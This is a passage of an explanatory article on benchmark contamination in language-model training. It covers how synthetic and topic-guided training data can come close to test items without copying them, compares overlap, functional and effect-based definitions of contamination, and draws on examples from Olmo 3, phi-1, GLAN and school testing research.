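# Benchmark contamination from synthetic data: how generated training material comes close to test questions without copying them

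## Benchmarks, contamination and synthetic training data

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training text, and the model's score may then overstate how well it handles new problems. Researchers first worried about test questions on the web that ended up in training data by accident. Developers now also train on synthetic data, which is text that a language model has written or rewritten. Synthetic data can closely resemble a benchmark's questions without containing any of them.

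### What a benchmark score estimates

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, break a benchmark down into the prompts, the expected outputs, and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. In the simplest case the function returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the benchmark score is the average over all items:

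score = (1/n) · Σ s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ is the i-th prompt, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, yᵢ is the expected answer and s is the scoring function. A model that gets 200 of 250 items right scores 80%.

The makers of the benchmark already have those 250 answers, so people use the score to estimate how well a model performs in the target domain, the wider class of problems that the items are supposed to sample, such as school arithmetic or short Python programs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for generalizing from the sample to that class: the test data are independent of the model, which among other things rules out training on them; the items are independent draws from a single distribution; and there are enough of them.

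The last condition is easy to quantify. With 250 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead over a rival means very little. A larger benchmark shrinks that error but does not correct for contamination, which violates the first condition.

Even without contamination, a benchmark score strictly estimates only how well a model would do on further items of the same kind from the same source. Expecting a model with a high score on one set of arithmetic problems to do as well on other sets requires a second inference, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation. Treating the score as a measure of general arithmetic skill is a further step, which they call conceptualization. Both need evidence beyond the score itself.

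Nine benchmarks recur in the research on this subject:

- MBPP: short Python programs from a one-sentence description, for example a function that flattens a nested list.
- HumanEval: short Python functions, which the model completes from a description of what they should do.
- LBPP: short programs again, mostly harder, from authors who wrote them with contamination in mind.
- CodeForces: problems from the programming-contest site of that name, with difficulty ratings.
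- GSM8K: school arithmetic in the form of word problems that take several steps.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions, arranged by subject.
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions.
- MuSR: reasoning over stories, such as working out the culprit in a murder mystery.
- ZebraLogic: logic puzzles in which a list of clues fixes who lives in which house and owns what.

### Splits, and the stages at which data enters

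The standard way to keep a test independent of a model is to divide the data before training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes using a training set to build the model and a test set to evaluate it. Developers usually reserve a third part, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model. Without it, they would have to choose by test score, and when many versions are compared this way, the winner's lead is partly due to luck.

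Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities published the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks used to guide development. The developers also reserved four benchmarks, including LBPP, and did not evaluate the model on them before release.

Training data and test data are harder to keep separate with language models. The training text is mostly a copy of a large part of the web, so it may include whatever people have posted about a benchmark. Some benchmarks also come with their own training split, which developers are allowed to use. The training mixture for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, included the GSM8K training split, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

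Training runs through several stages, and data enters at each of them. Developers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of material such as web pages, academic papers and code. In the next stage, called mid-training or annealing, developers train the model on a smaller, higher-quality mixture aimed at skills such as mathematics. They also lower the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining amount, but the proportion varies a good deal between models. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report pretraining their model Soofi S on about 20 trillion tokens and then annealing it on about 6.6 trillion, about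 a quarter of the combined total. Many developers also add a short stage of training on long documents.

Post-training turns the result into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from example prompts with good answers. In preference tuning it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and is trained with a reward signal, often an automatic check of correctness, that makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

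The late stages of training matter more than their size suggests. Ettinger and colleagues kept questions and answers, chat transcripts and other task data out of pretraining, partly because such data "tends to have an outsized impact on evaluation results". Because earlier work had found that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, they searched for test items mainly in the mid-training and long-document stages.

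### Contamination in its plain form

In the simplest case, a test item appears word for word in the training data. Chen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Write a Python function to check if a number is prime", which appears once in the training set and once in the test set.

Suppose contamination has led a model to memorise the answers to a share c of the items, and the model solves the remaining items with probability p, its true level in the target domain. Its expected score is then c + (1 − c)p. With c = 20% and p = 60%, the expected score is 68% rather than 60%.

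Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set verbatim in a dataset that the Olmo team had released for reinforcement learning. The team has since corrected the error. In an earlier survey, *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024) had identified pretraining as the main risk and considered fine-tuning much safer, since its datasets are small and developers control them closely. The ZebraLogic case is a reason to doubt that small datasets used after pretraining stay free of test questions without checks.

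A copy of a test question in the training data does not always raise the score, though. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same 100-billion-token mid-training twice, once with the test items they had found and once without. Removing the items lowered results substantially on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. The model scored near zero on a set of hard programming problems either way. GSM8K had leaked completely, but the model did better on it after the run without the test items. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the questions in the evaluation. The formula above therefore describes a model that has memorised the answers and can retrieve them in the test, which contamination makes possible but does not guarantee.

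Decontamination means searching the training data for test items and deleting the matches. The usual sign of a match is n-gram overlap, a shared run of n consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3.

Take the prime-number prompt again and set n to 8. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the prompt has eleven words and therefore contains four runs of eight:

1. write a python function to check if a
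2. a python function to check if a number
3. python function to check if a number is
4. function to check if a number is prime

Suppose a web page in the training data reads "Homework 3: write a Python function to check if a number is prime, then time it." All four of the prompt's eight-word runs occur in that sentence, so the filter removes the page. At n = 13 it would have found nothing, because an eleven-word prompt contains no run of thirteen words, so short items need a smaller n or a separate rule. Another page reads "Given an integer greater than one, return True when nothing divides it except one and itself." This is the same exercise, but it shares no two consecutive words with the prompt, so the filter keeps the page.

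Real filters add refinements for speed and accuracy. The Olmo 3 tool checks n-grams at regular intervals through each document. When it finds a match, it extends the comparison in both directions, counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match, and discards the document if the count passes a threshold. The tool found a lot of contamination, including some older datasets that contained complete validation or test splits, with the fields of each benchmark item inserted into a template.

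### Why developers train on synthetic data

A model called the generator writes synthetic data, usually starting from existing text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) prompt the generator to rewrite a web page as, for example, a tutorial, a table with a question about it, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution.

One reason to generate training data is the limited supply of existing text. Niklaus and colleagues point out that datasets already cover most of the web that a crawler can reach, and that the volume of usable text has levelled off while the amount needed to train models keeps growing.

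Training on rewritten text works, at least as measured by benchmark scores. Niklaus and colleagues trained small models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged the results over twelve benchmarks. The best ordinary web dataset gave 13.8 points, compared with 15.3 for a mixture in which half the tokens were web pages rewritten as word problems.

Synthetic data is also cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), generating the raw material for one post-training dataset cost $15.56. Nearly all of the $1,068 total went on using a second model to judge the 105,882 pairs of texts that remained after filtering.

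Licences also affect which synthetic data teams use. The Olmo team liked an existing collection of rewritten mathematics pages, but its terms carried restrictions from the model that had generated it, so the team reproduced the collection with a different generator. In a short trial run, the new version raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points. The team tested 25 sources of mathematical data this way, over 80 trial runs, and kept five.

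Developers judge a synthetic dataset by the benchmark scores of models trained on it. If the generated text raises those scores partly by resembling the benchmarks, the scores overstate the dataset's value, and developers who select sources by score will tend to keep the ones that most resemble the benchmarks.

The amounts are large. In the Olmo 3 mid-training mixture, the sources that the team labels synthetic add up to 57.5 billion of 99.95 billion tokens:

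| Part of the mixture | Billions of tokens | Labelled synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2 | yes |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | yes |
| Python code | 10.0 | yes |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | yes |
| Instructions with replies | 6.1 | yes |
| Web pages | 27.4 | no |
| Code from GitHub | 10.0 | no |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0 | no |

Five billion of the instruction tokens come from Flan, a collection built by applying templates to benchmark data. Excluding Flan, the synthetic share is still a little over half. The pretraining mixture consisted of what Ettinger and colleagues call natural data, so the synthetic share across both stages is about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes late in training, when it has the most influence on scores.

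Other developers use generated text from the start. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens while preparing a 20-trillion-token mixture for Arcee AI's model Trinity Large (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web documents, some in question-and-answer form. Because the 8 trillion figure counts tokens generated rather than tokens used, it does not give the synthetic share of the final mixture.

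A generator can produce text on a benchmark's subjects and in its format. It can even produce a semantic duplicate of a test item, which is an exercise in different words whose solution also solves the item, like the second prime-number page above. A search for shared runs of words will flag little of this text. Can such training data still make the score misleading if nobody copied a test item?

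## How close a training item can come to a test item

A training item can share a test item's wording, its answer, the method that solves it, its subject or its format, in almost any combination. An invented item in the style of GSM8K makes the combinations easy to compare:

> Mara picks 60 apples. She gives 12 to a neighbour and packs the rest into bags of 8. How many bags does she fill?

A solver subtracts 12 from 60 and divides the remaining 48 by 8, which gives 6 bags.

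### One test item and seven training items

The training items below run from the closest to the most distant.

1. Exact duplicate: the same 24 words, perhaps in the middle of a longer web page.
2. Paraphrase or translation: "After picking 60 apples and giving a neighbour 12 of them, Mara bags the remainder in eights. What number of bags does that make?" A German version of the Mara item belongs here too.
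3. Same problem with new names and numbers: "Tom picks 75 plums. He gives 15 to a neighbour and packs the rest into boxes of 12. How many boxes does he fill?" The answer is 5.
4. Semantic duplicate in a more general form: "A depot holds N parcels, sends r of them back and loads the others onto carts that carry k each. Give a formula for the number of full carts." The answer is (N − r)/k, rounded down.
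5. Same topic and format, different solution: "Ines picks 35 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many apples does she pick over the two days?" The answer is 105.
6. Same topic only: "Growers pick apples by hand and pack them loosely, because a bruised apple spoils faster."
7. Same format only: "One lamp flashes every 6 seconds and another every 10. They have just flashed together. How many seconds will pass before they do so again?" The answer is 30.

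In the table, the method is to subtract and then divide, the subject is fruit picking, and the format is a short story followed by a question with one whole number as its answer.

| Training item | Wording | Answer | Method | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paraphrase or translation | hardly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New names and numbers (plums) | partly | no | yes | yes | yes |
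| More general problem (carts) | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Same topic and format (Ines) | hardly | no | no | yes | yes |
| Same topic only (growers) | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Same format only (lamps) | hardly | no | no | no | yes |

The list is ordered by how much of the solution a training item supplies, and shared wording doesn't always decrease in the same order. The plum problem shares eight consecutive words with the Mara item but has a different answer. The paraphrase has the same answer even though it never shares more than two consecutive words with the item. The order at the bottom of the list is arbitrary because a shared subject and a shared format are different kinds of similarity, and neither is closer than the other.

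The paraphrase, the plum problem and the cart problem are semantic duplicates of the Mara item. The Ines problem and the sentence about growers are only topically similar to it.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report real pairs at several of these distances in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. One HumanEval task is to write a function that converts a number to a base below 10. The public pretraining dataset RedPajama contains a function that does this for bases up to 16, which is a more general problem, as in the carts example. An age puzzle in GSM8K's training split takes the same steps as one in its test split, with different people and numbers, as in the plums example.

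The testing researcher James Popham calls such near-copies "clone items" in *Teaching to the Test?* (2001), an article published by the American educators' association ASCD. In his example, "Gloria has 14 pears but ate 3" becomes the same arithmetic problem about Joe and his bananas.

### Three definitions of contamination

Researchers agree that an exact copy with its answer is contamination. Whether the other cases on the list count depends on the definition, and researchers define contamination in three ways: by overlap, by function and by effect.

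The overlap definition compares texts. Write D_train for the set of training items and D_test for the set of test items. Chen and colleagues define exact contamination as the existence of an item d such that

d ∈ D_train and d ∈ D_test

and syntactic contamination as the existence of an item d such that

F(d) ∈ D_train and d ∈ D_test

where F is a change of punctuation, spacing, synonyms, word forms or sentence structure that preserves the meaning. They acknowledge a dispute over whether such rewordings count, because it is hard to tell whether a model that has seen one is recalling or reasoning. They decide to count them. They have no class for items that share only a method.

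Other versions of this definition differ in when two items count as the same. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) leaves this to a function b(x, x′), which equals 1 if the items count as the same and 0 otherwise. *DCR* (2025) counts a test question as leaked if some training item has a similarity score of at least θ against it. For the question and answer to count as leaked together, the two answers must also match. The plum problem cannot meet that condition because its answer is 5, not 6. Xu and colleagues treat exposure to questions with their answers as the most severe level, above exposure to the questions alone.

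The cart problem is a counterexample to all of this. Rewording the Mara item would not produce it, and its answer is a formula, yet a model that has learned it needs only to substitute 60, 12 and 8 to answer the Mara item. The overlap definition also counts too much, because it includes leaked copies that don't change the score, such as the hard programming problems on which Olmo 3 scored near zero with or without the leak.

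Under the functional definition from Spiesberger and colleagues, a training item x duplicates a test item t if learning to solve x suffices to solve t, regardless of how similar their texts are. x can duplicate t without t duplicating x. The cart problem duplicates the Mara item because the Mara item is a special case of it. A training item about only how many apples Mara has left after her gift does not duplicate the Mara item, because it covers only the first of two steps.

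The rule is hard to apply. Spiesberger and colleagues had language models label the pairs for CodeForces contest problems under a looser rule, which also counted a training problem as a duplicate if it supplied the insight for a major part of the test problem. Even so, the judge model gave a non-duplicate label 30.4% of the time when human annotators had marked the test problem as a special case of the training problem.

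A deeper problem is that what "suffices" depends on how hard the item is and who is learning. Almost any school chapter on subtraction and division contains exercises that suffice for the Mara item, so on a literal reading an arithmetic course contaminates an arithmetic test. For an olympiad problem, very little short of the problem itself would suffice. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. This is consistent with sufficiency depending on difficulty, although easy problems may simply be more common.

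In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define a model as contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated and the inflation does not carry over to comparable items. They object to defining contamination by whether test data entered the training set, for two reasons. Internet-scale training sets contain examples of almost any task, which blurs the line between contaminated and uncontaminated models. Developers can also inflate a score without training on any test item, by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

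The definition needs a benchmark D, a comparable reference benchmark R and a group of reference models. Let S_D(M) and S_R(M) be the scores of model M. The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so the reference models supply a conversion H. It finds the percentile that M's score on R reaches among the reference models, and returns the score at the same percentile on D. The model M is δ-contaminated if

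S_D(M) − H(S_R(M)) > δ

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, so it is expected to score 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, which is 35 points higher than expected.

The result then depends on the choice of R, which can consist of rewordings of D's items, new items made to resemble them, or a different benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA for GSM8K. A model that has memorised the exact text of the Mara item fails on the rewordings. A model that has memorised the item's meaning passes the rewordings but fails on new items of the same kind. A model trained on hundreds of plum problems may pass both and do worse only on the other benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this last case by far the mildest.

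The definition has a counterexample too. If a developer trains on every item of both D and R, both scores rise, the difference disappears, and the model counts as clean even though it has seen the whole test. The definition also misses contamination that the reference models share. If practice has given every reference model 10 extra points on D alone, then H already includes those points, and another model with the same gain shows no excess. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that contaminated reference models make their test more lenient.

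### Single items and whole distributions

Overlap and function both compare one training item with one test item. A training set can also be close to a benchmark as a whole, without a duplicate of any particular item. Three distributions help to keep the two kinds of closeness apart:

- P_train, the distribution of the text that the model trains on;
- P_bench, the distribution from which the benchmark's makers drew its items, including all the items they could have drawn but did not;
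- P_target, the distribution of problems in the target domain.

Write A(P) for the score that the model would get on average on fresh items from P. The error of the reported score, which is measured on D_test, splits into two parts:

score − A(P_target) = [score − A(P_bench)] + [A(P_bench) − A(P_target)]

The first bracket is the gap between a pupil's score on the test items and the score the same pupil would get on other items of the same kind. Luck in the choice of items and memorising the items both contribute to it. In Popham's example, a vocabulary test samples 25 words from a list of 500, and a pupil who knows 300 of the 500 should get about 15 right. If the teacher drills the 25 words, the pupil scores 100% but has learned only about ten new words and now knows about 62% of the list, so the first bracket accounts for the whole error of about 38 percentage points.

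The second bracket is the error in what Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation. Suppose that P_bench consists entirely of stories about subtracting and then dividing, and P_target is school arithmetic in general. A model trained on plum problems might score 95% on both the benchmark and new items like it, but 60% on school arithmetic. No test items have leaked, and the benchmark score is an accurate estimate of A(P_bench). Shallow generalization has the same form, because A(P_bench) rises and A(P_target) does not rise with it.

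*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies what a model can learn in training by what the information is about: the test item, the document behind the item, the event that later settled its answer, or the population from which the item came. Its central claim is that keeping a test set private prevents only leaks of the item itself. When the information is about the population, Angulo and colleagues argue, the score shows no sign of inflation because what it measures has changed. Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations they examined, only three fully reported a check for this.

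The ARC Prize, a competition built on grid puzzles, scores entries on private puzzles, which rules out plain memorisation. Its organisers believe that models can still overfit when the public training puzzles and the private test puzzles are too similar, and that this is now happening with the first two versions of the benchmark (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). As evidence, they report that a model drew correct inferences about the puzzles from only the format of the number grids. They cannot tell whether developers caused the overfitting on purpose.

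Developers can also deliberately move P_train towards P_bench. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how to select web documents that resemble benchmark examples. The researchers turned more than 14,000 benchmark examples and 10 million sampled documents into vectors, ranked the documents by their closeness to an example, and trained a classifier to extend the ranking to the full collection. Even the top documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the benchmark examples, so the method shifts the whole distribution while most of the text stays far from any single item.

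### Hard cases

A textbook chapter that teaches exactly the method a test item needs is clean if judged by overlap, but its exercises are duplicates if judged by function. Judged by effect, the chapter is clean if the model can now solve comparable problems elsewhere, as a good chapter should enable it to do. Angulo and colleagues offer a way to decide between these judgments. They count earlier access to material as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability the test claims to measure. For the Mara item, that ability is the method the chapter teaches, so the chapter is not contamination by this criterion.

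A model needs no method to answer a question of fact if its training text contains the answer. One MMLU item asks what meat goes into a Reuben sandwich. Yang and colleagues found a passage in the Flan collection that lists the ingredients, including corned beef, followed by the same question. They count it as a rephrased test item. An encyclopedia article with the same list would also supply the answer, and few people would want to remove encyclopedias from training data. The problem is worse for a benchmark that was written from public documents but meant to test reasoning. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test built from published case reports, where a model trained on those reports can recall the association it was supposed to infer.

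A benchmark's training and test splits can contain nearly identical questions, so a generator that paraphrases only the training split, which developers may use, can produce paraphrases of test items by accident. In MATH, a collection of competition problems, one test item asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training item asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Yang and colleagues found 79 such cases, 1.6% of the test set. In MathInstruct, a larger collection that draws on MATH, they found matches for 769 of the MATH test items, or 15.4%. The rest of the generator's output duplicates no test item but comes from a distribution close to P_bench, so it can still widen the second bracket.

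The definitions differ most when training items come from a template that could have produced the test item. For example, a program might fill in the Mara story with one of 20 names, one of 10 fruits, a harvest of 20 to 99, a gift of 1 to 19 and a bag size of 2 to 12, which allows about 3.3 million different problems. If a developer trains on 10,000 random ones, the chance that the Mara item itself is among them is about 0.3%, so a search for exact copies will almost certainly find nothing, even though all 10,000 are duplicates by function.

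Programs generate some benchmarks. MuSR generated its stories from logic trees, and Spiesberger and colleagues used the original code to generate 250 new test problems. Anyone can use such code to generate training data, which samples directly from P_bench, the distribution that the test questions came from.

Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators test for this sort of closeness by changing the items in ways that preserve the skill being tested, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and report the scores on both versions. A drop beyond chance is evidence that the model relied on the pattern. But a model trained on the template above would easily handle new names and numbers, because it has practised those changes. Only a change that the template never makes, such as the extra clause, could reveal that the model relies on the pattern.

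A translated test item shares no run of words with the original, and Chen and colleagues do not include translation in their list of changes. It still works as a duplicate if the model can transfer what it learned from one language to the other. Yang and colleagues point out that the model then only needs to translate, whatever the question was meant to test. Angulo and colleagues put translations in the same class as verbatim copies, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented both. Their criterion depends on an item's history, which the text alone may not reveal. For example, keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the plum problem if someone wrote it by altering the Mara item, but not if a schoolbook author thought of it independently, even though the wording would be identical in both cases.

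### Where legitimate teaching ends

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) say in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that using knowledge of the test's tasks in training "is not a malpractice". Examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing the pretraining mixture by benchmark results. A model trained only to continue web text is poorly prepared to answer questions, and they see no reason developers should not close that gap. But they think this practice distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

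*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) defines contamination much more broadly, as any "semantically neighboring information sufficient to point toward the correct answer", including fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic data. The plum and cart problems clearly meet this definition, and the textbook chapter probably does too.

Schools had this argument decades earlier. Mehrens (1989), in *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests*, sets out a scale of seven practices that he devised with a colleague:

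1. general instruction that takes no account of what the tests measure;
2. teaching test-taking skills;
3. teaching objectives chosen by looking at a variety of tests;
4. teaching the objectives of the one test that the pupils will take;
5. doing so in the format of its questions;
6. practising on a published parallel form of the test;
7. practising on the test itself.

General instruction is always ethical on this scale, and practice on a parallel form or on the test itself never is. Mehrens places the boundary between these extremes, at a point that depends on what people want to conclude from the score. If they want to draw the usual conclusion, about a broad range of skills, then teaching the objectives of one specific test already crosses the boundary. By that standard, selecting web pages for their closeness to a single benchmark does too.

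A benchmark's training split is much like a parallel form of a test. Mehrens rules out practice on parallel forms, but machine learning permits training on the split. That training is fine when a researcher reports only how well a method learns P_bench from examples. But schools want to know about P_target, as does nearly everyone who reads a language model's score as a sign of mathematical or programming ability. Popham says that in schools, practice on clone items destroys the inference from the score to the skill as surely as practice on the items themselves.

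The strongest reply in the developers' defense is that training data could come to cover P_target. If developers can include every common task in the training data, a model may serve its users well even if it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call this objection valid, but they argue that developers who take this approach should say openly that they have given up the separation of training and test. They add that a model that fills in perfectly between familiar examples may still lack skill on new ones.

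## How topic-guided generation brings training data near a benchmark

In topic-guided generation, developers prompt a generator with entries from a list or tree of subjects. This makes the output more varied, because generators otherwise tend to repeat themselves. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who introduced Microsoft's small coding model phi-1 in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, expected a plain request for a programming textbook to produce the same concepts and solutions "over and over with minor changes", because a language model tends to follow the most probable path. The topic list also determines what the training data covers, which may include the subjects a benchmark tests.

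### From a subject list to training text

Systems differ in detail, but most follow roughly these six steps, shown here for sociology with an invented prompt:

1. List the subjects. Developers write a list, or have a model draft one and then edit it. Sociology is on it.
2. Split them. A model divides sociology into topics such as social class, and social class into points such as the difference between status and income.
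3. Fill in a prompt template. The template adds an audience and a format: "Write an exam question for first-year students on the difference between status and income. Give four options and explain the right one."
4. Generate. The generator answers this prompt and many thousands like it.
5. Filter. Programs or other models remove malformed, repetitive or poor items, and usually any item that matches a test question.
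6. Mix. Developers combine what remains with web text and other data, often in proportions that they settle by trial runs.

The generator might write a question about a retired judge who lives on a small pension but whose advice the whole town still seeks, with "high status, low income" as the right option. This could closely resemble an MMLU question without any copying, because MMLU has a sociology section with four-option questions, and the difference between status and income is an obvious thing to ask about. The prompt has already fixed the subject, level and format, so little more than the scenario and wording is left to chance.

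### Where developers get their topics

For phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. They varied the prompts by topic and target audience, and chose topics that promote reasoning and basic algorithmic skills. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises, each a short description of a Python function followed by its code. They varied the exercise prompts by constraining the function's name. They withhold some details of the generation as proprietary, but say the goal is to write simple Python functions from descriptions, as in HumanEval, so the overlap in subject and format is deliberate.

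phi-1.5 extended the method to common sense. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, selected 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens on science, daily activities, theory of mind and similar subjects. They added samples of web text to the prompts for variety. The paper does not include the list, so outsiders cannot compare it with a benchmark's subjects item by item. The broad areas do match tests on which the paper reports results: ARC (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC Prize), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and SIQA (social situations). The paper says that good synthetic data takes "strategic topic selection, and a deep understanding of knowledge gaps". It does not explain how the developers found the gaps. If they found them through benchmark results, the topic list carries information about the benchmarks.

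After phi-1.5, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released an open dataset called Cosmopedia. According to Analytics India Magazine, it contains over 30 million textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles, totalling 25 billion tokens, and lists the prompt, seed source, format and audience for each. Many seeds were samples of web pages, which have no particular connection to a benchmark. Others came from course outlines and teaching sites such as Khan Academy, which share subjects with MMLU because both follow school and university curricula. Hugging Face wrote that it aimed "to cover many topics with few duplicates". The second version has over 34,000 topics, and 40% of the mixture is at middle-school level, which Turing Post says is meant to improve common sense and science knowledge. The choice of audience can therefore also bring the data closer to a test.

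GLAN, also from Microsoft, copies the structure of an education system. In *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to list the fields of human knowledge, and human annotators voted on which to keep, leaving 126 disciplines. For each discipline GPT-4 listed 100 to 200 subjects, and for each subject it wrote a syllabus of 10 to 30 class sessions with about five key concepts per session. A program then drew one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts, GPT-4 wrote a homework question that used them, and GPT-3.5 answered it.

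GLAN generated 10 million question-and-answer pairs, or roughly 79,000 per discipline, while MMLU has about 250 test questions per subject. Sociology and chemistry appear in both GLAN's tree and MMLU's subject list, although nobody derived either from the other.

Some systems take the topics from the benchmark itself. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *DataGen*, which lets users supply topics such as "economics" and "sports" or has a model extract them from a dataset's own examples. They applied it to GSM8K, MMLU and two other benchmarks. When they turned the texts into vectors, the generated items fell within the region the original items occupied. Yet on average only 3.83% of the entities in the texts, such as people and places, appeared in both sets.

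In *CRAFT Your Dataset* (December 2025), Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues let users choose the topics of generated training data by writing a few sample tasks by hand. For biology, they advise spreading the samples over subtopics such as genetics, anatomy and physiology. Their method, CRAFT, retrieves the texts most similar to the samples from a collection of 383 million documents, and a 7-billion-parameter model turns each text into a similar task. A filter then removes badly formatted output and near-copies of the samples or of other outputs. The evaluation tasks include multiple-choice questions in biology and medicine, so the topics of the training data match those of the tests by design.

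Niklaus and colleagues' 2026 pipeline has no topic list because it generates every text by rewriting a web page. Datology AI calls this "source rephrasing" and contrasts it with a "generator-driven" approach, in which a large model writes from its own knowledge. In rephrasing, the web page determines the subject, but the developers still choose the format and which prompts to keep.

### How a benchmark's content gets in

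Training on questions about a benchmark's subjects may raise the score only slightly. GLAN covered academic subjects very broadly, but training Mistral 7B on its questions raised the model's MMLU score only from 62.3% to 62.9%. The same training raised its GSM8K score from 43.4% to 80.8% and its score on the harder part of ARC from 53.9% to 81.1%. One likely reason is that many MMLU questions depend on facts that a model either picked up in pretraining or did not, whereas practice in writing out the steps helps with word problems.

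The phi-1.5 results are uneven too. Phi-1.5 scored 53% on SIQA, while a sister model trained only on filtered web text scored 41%. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the scores were 73% and 60%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, both scored about 48%. Synthetic textbooks differ from web pages in style as well as topic, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the topics contributed.

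A generator may also have been trained on the benchmark itself, in which case it can reproduce a test problem in other words when asked for a Python exercise. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI reported finding 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. They looked for rephrased problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions with answers from an earlier OpenAI model, davinci-003. For each of the 164 HumanEval problems, they found the most similar CodeAlpaca item and asked GPT-4 whether it was a rephrased version. GPT-4 classified the item as rephrased for 21 problems (12.8%). One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and a CodeAlpaca item has the same task, with a solution that uses a loop.

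The audit found near-copies, but it cannot establish that the generator produced them from memory. Adding the numbers from 1 to n is a common exercise in programming courses, and a generator that had never seen HumanEval would eventually write it. The same audit found rephrased versions of 31 HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of code from public repositories. A better test would count near-copies of problems published after the generator's training ended, because those could result from common subjects but not from memory.

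Prompts that ask for exam questions produce training data in the format of an exam. Gunasekar and colleagues trained a base model on textbooks and filtered code, and it scored 29% on HumanEval. Fine-tuning it on a set of generated exercises, with fewer than 180 million tokens, raised the score to 50.6%. In CRAFT, multiple-choice samples lead to a multiple-choice dataset, and a model trained on that dataset answers with a single letter.

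Filtering can also bring training data closer to a benchmark, even before any data is generated. For phi-1, GPT-4 rated about 100,000 code files by their educational value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on the ratings reduced 35 billion tokens of code to about 6 billion. A small model trained on the selected code reached 17.7% on HumanEval, compared with 12.2% for one trained on the unfiltered code. The phi-1 paper's example of a valuable file contains short, self-contained functions with one-line descriptions, much like those in HumanEval, while its example of a poor file sets up variables for a text-editor plug-in.

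A classifier trained on answers to Reddit questions and on instructions with replies selected the text in DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web dataset. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that this filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%, but left HellaSwag at about 60% and the quiz benchmark TriviaQA at about 44%. This pattern would appear if the filter favored text that resembles exam answers, but also if it favored academic content, which MMLU legitimately tests.

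Developers can build such preferences into synthetic data by rewriting text more often when they rate it highly. For Nemotron-CC, a web dataset with 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, developers sorted pages into quality tiers, then rewrote the top tier in five styles and the bottom tier once.

### Keeping whatever raises the score

Developers choose topics and prompts by benchmark score, just as they choose whole data sources. This can bring a dataset closer to a benchmark even if no prompt mentions the benchmark and the generator was never trained on it.

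Suppose the score of version k of a dataset is

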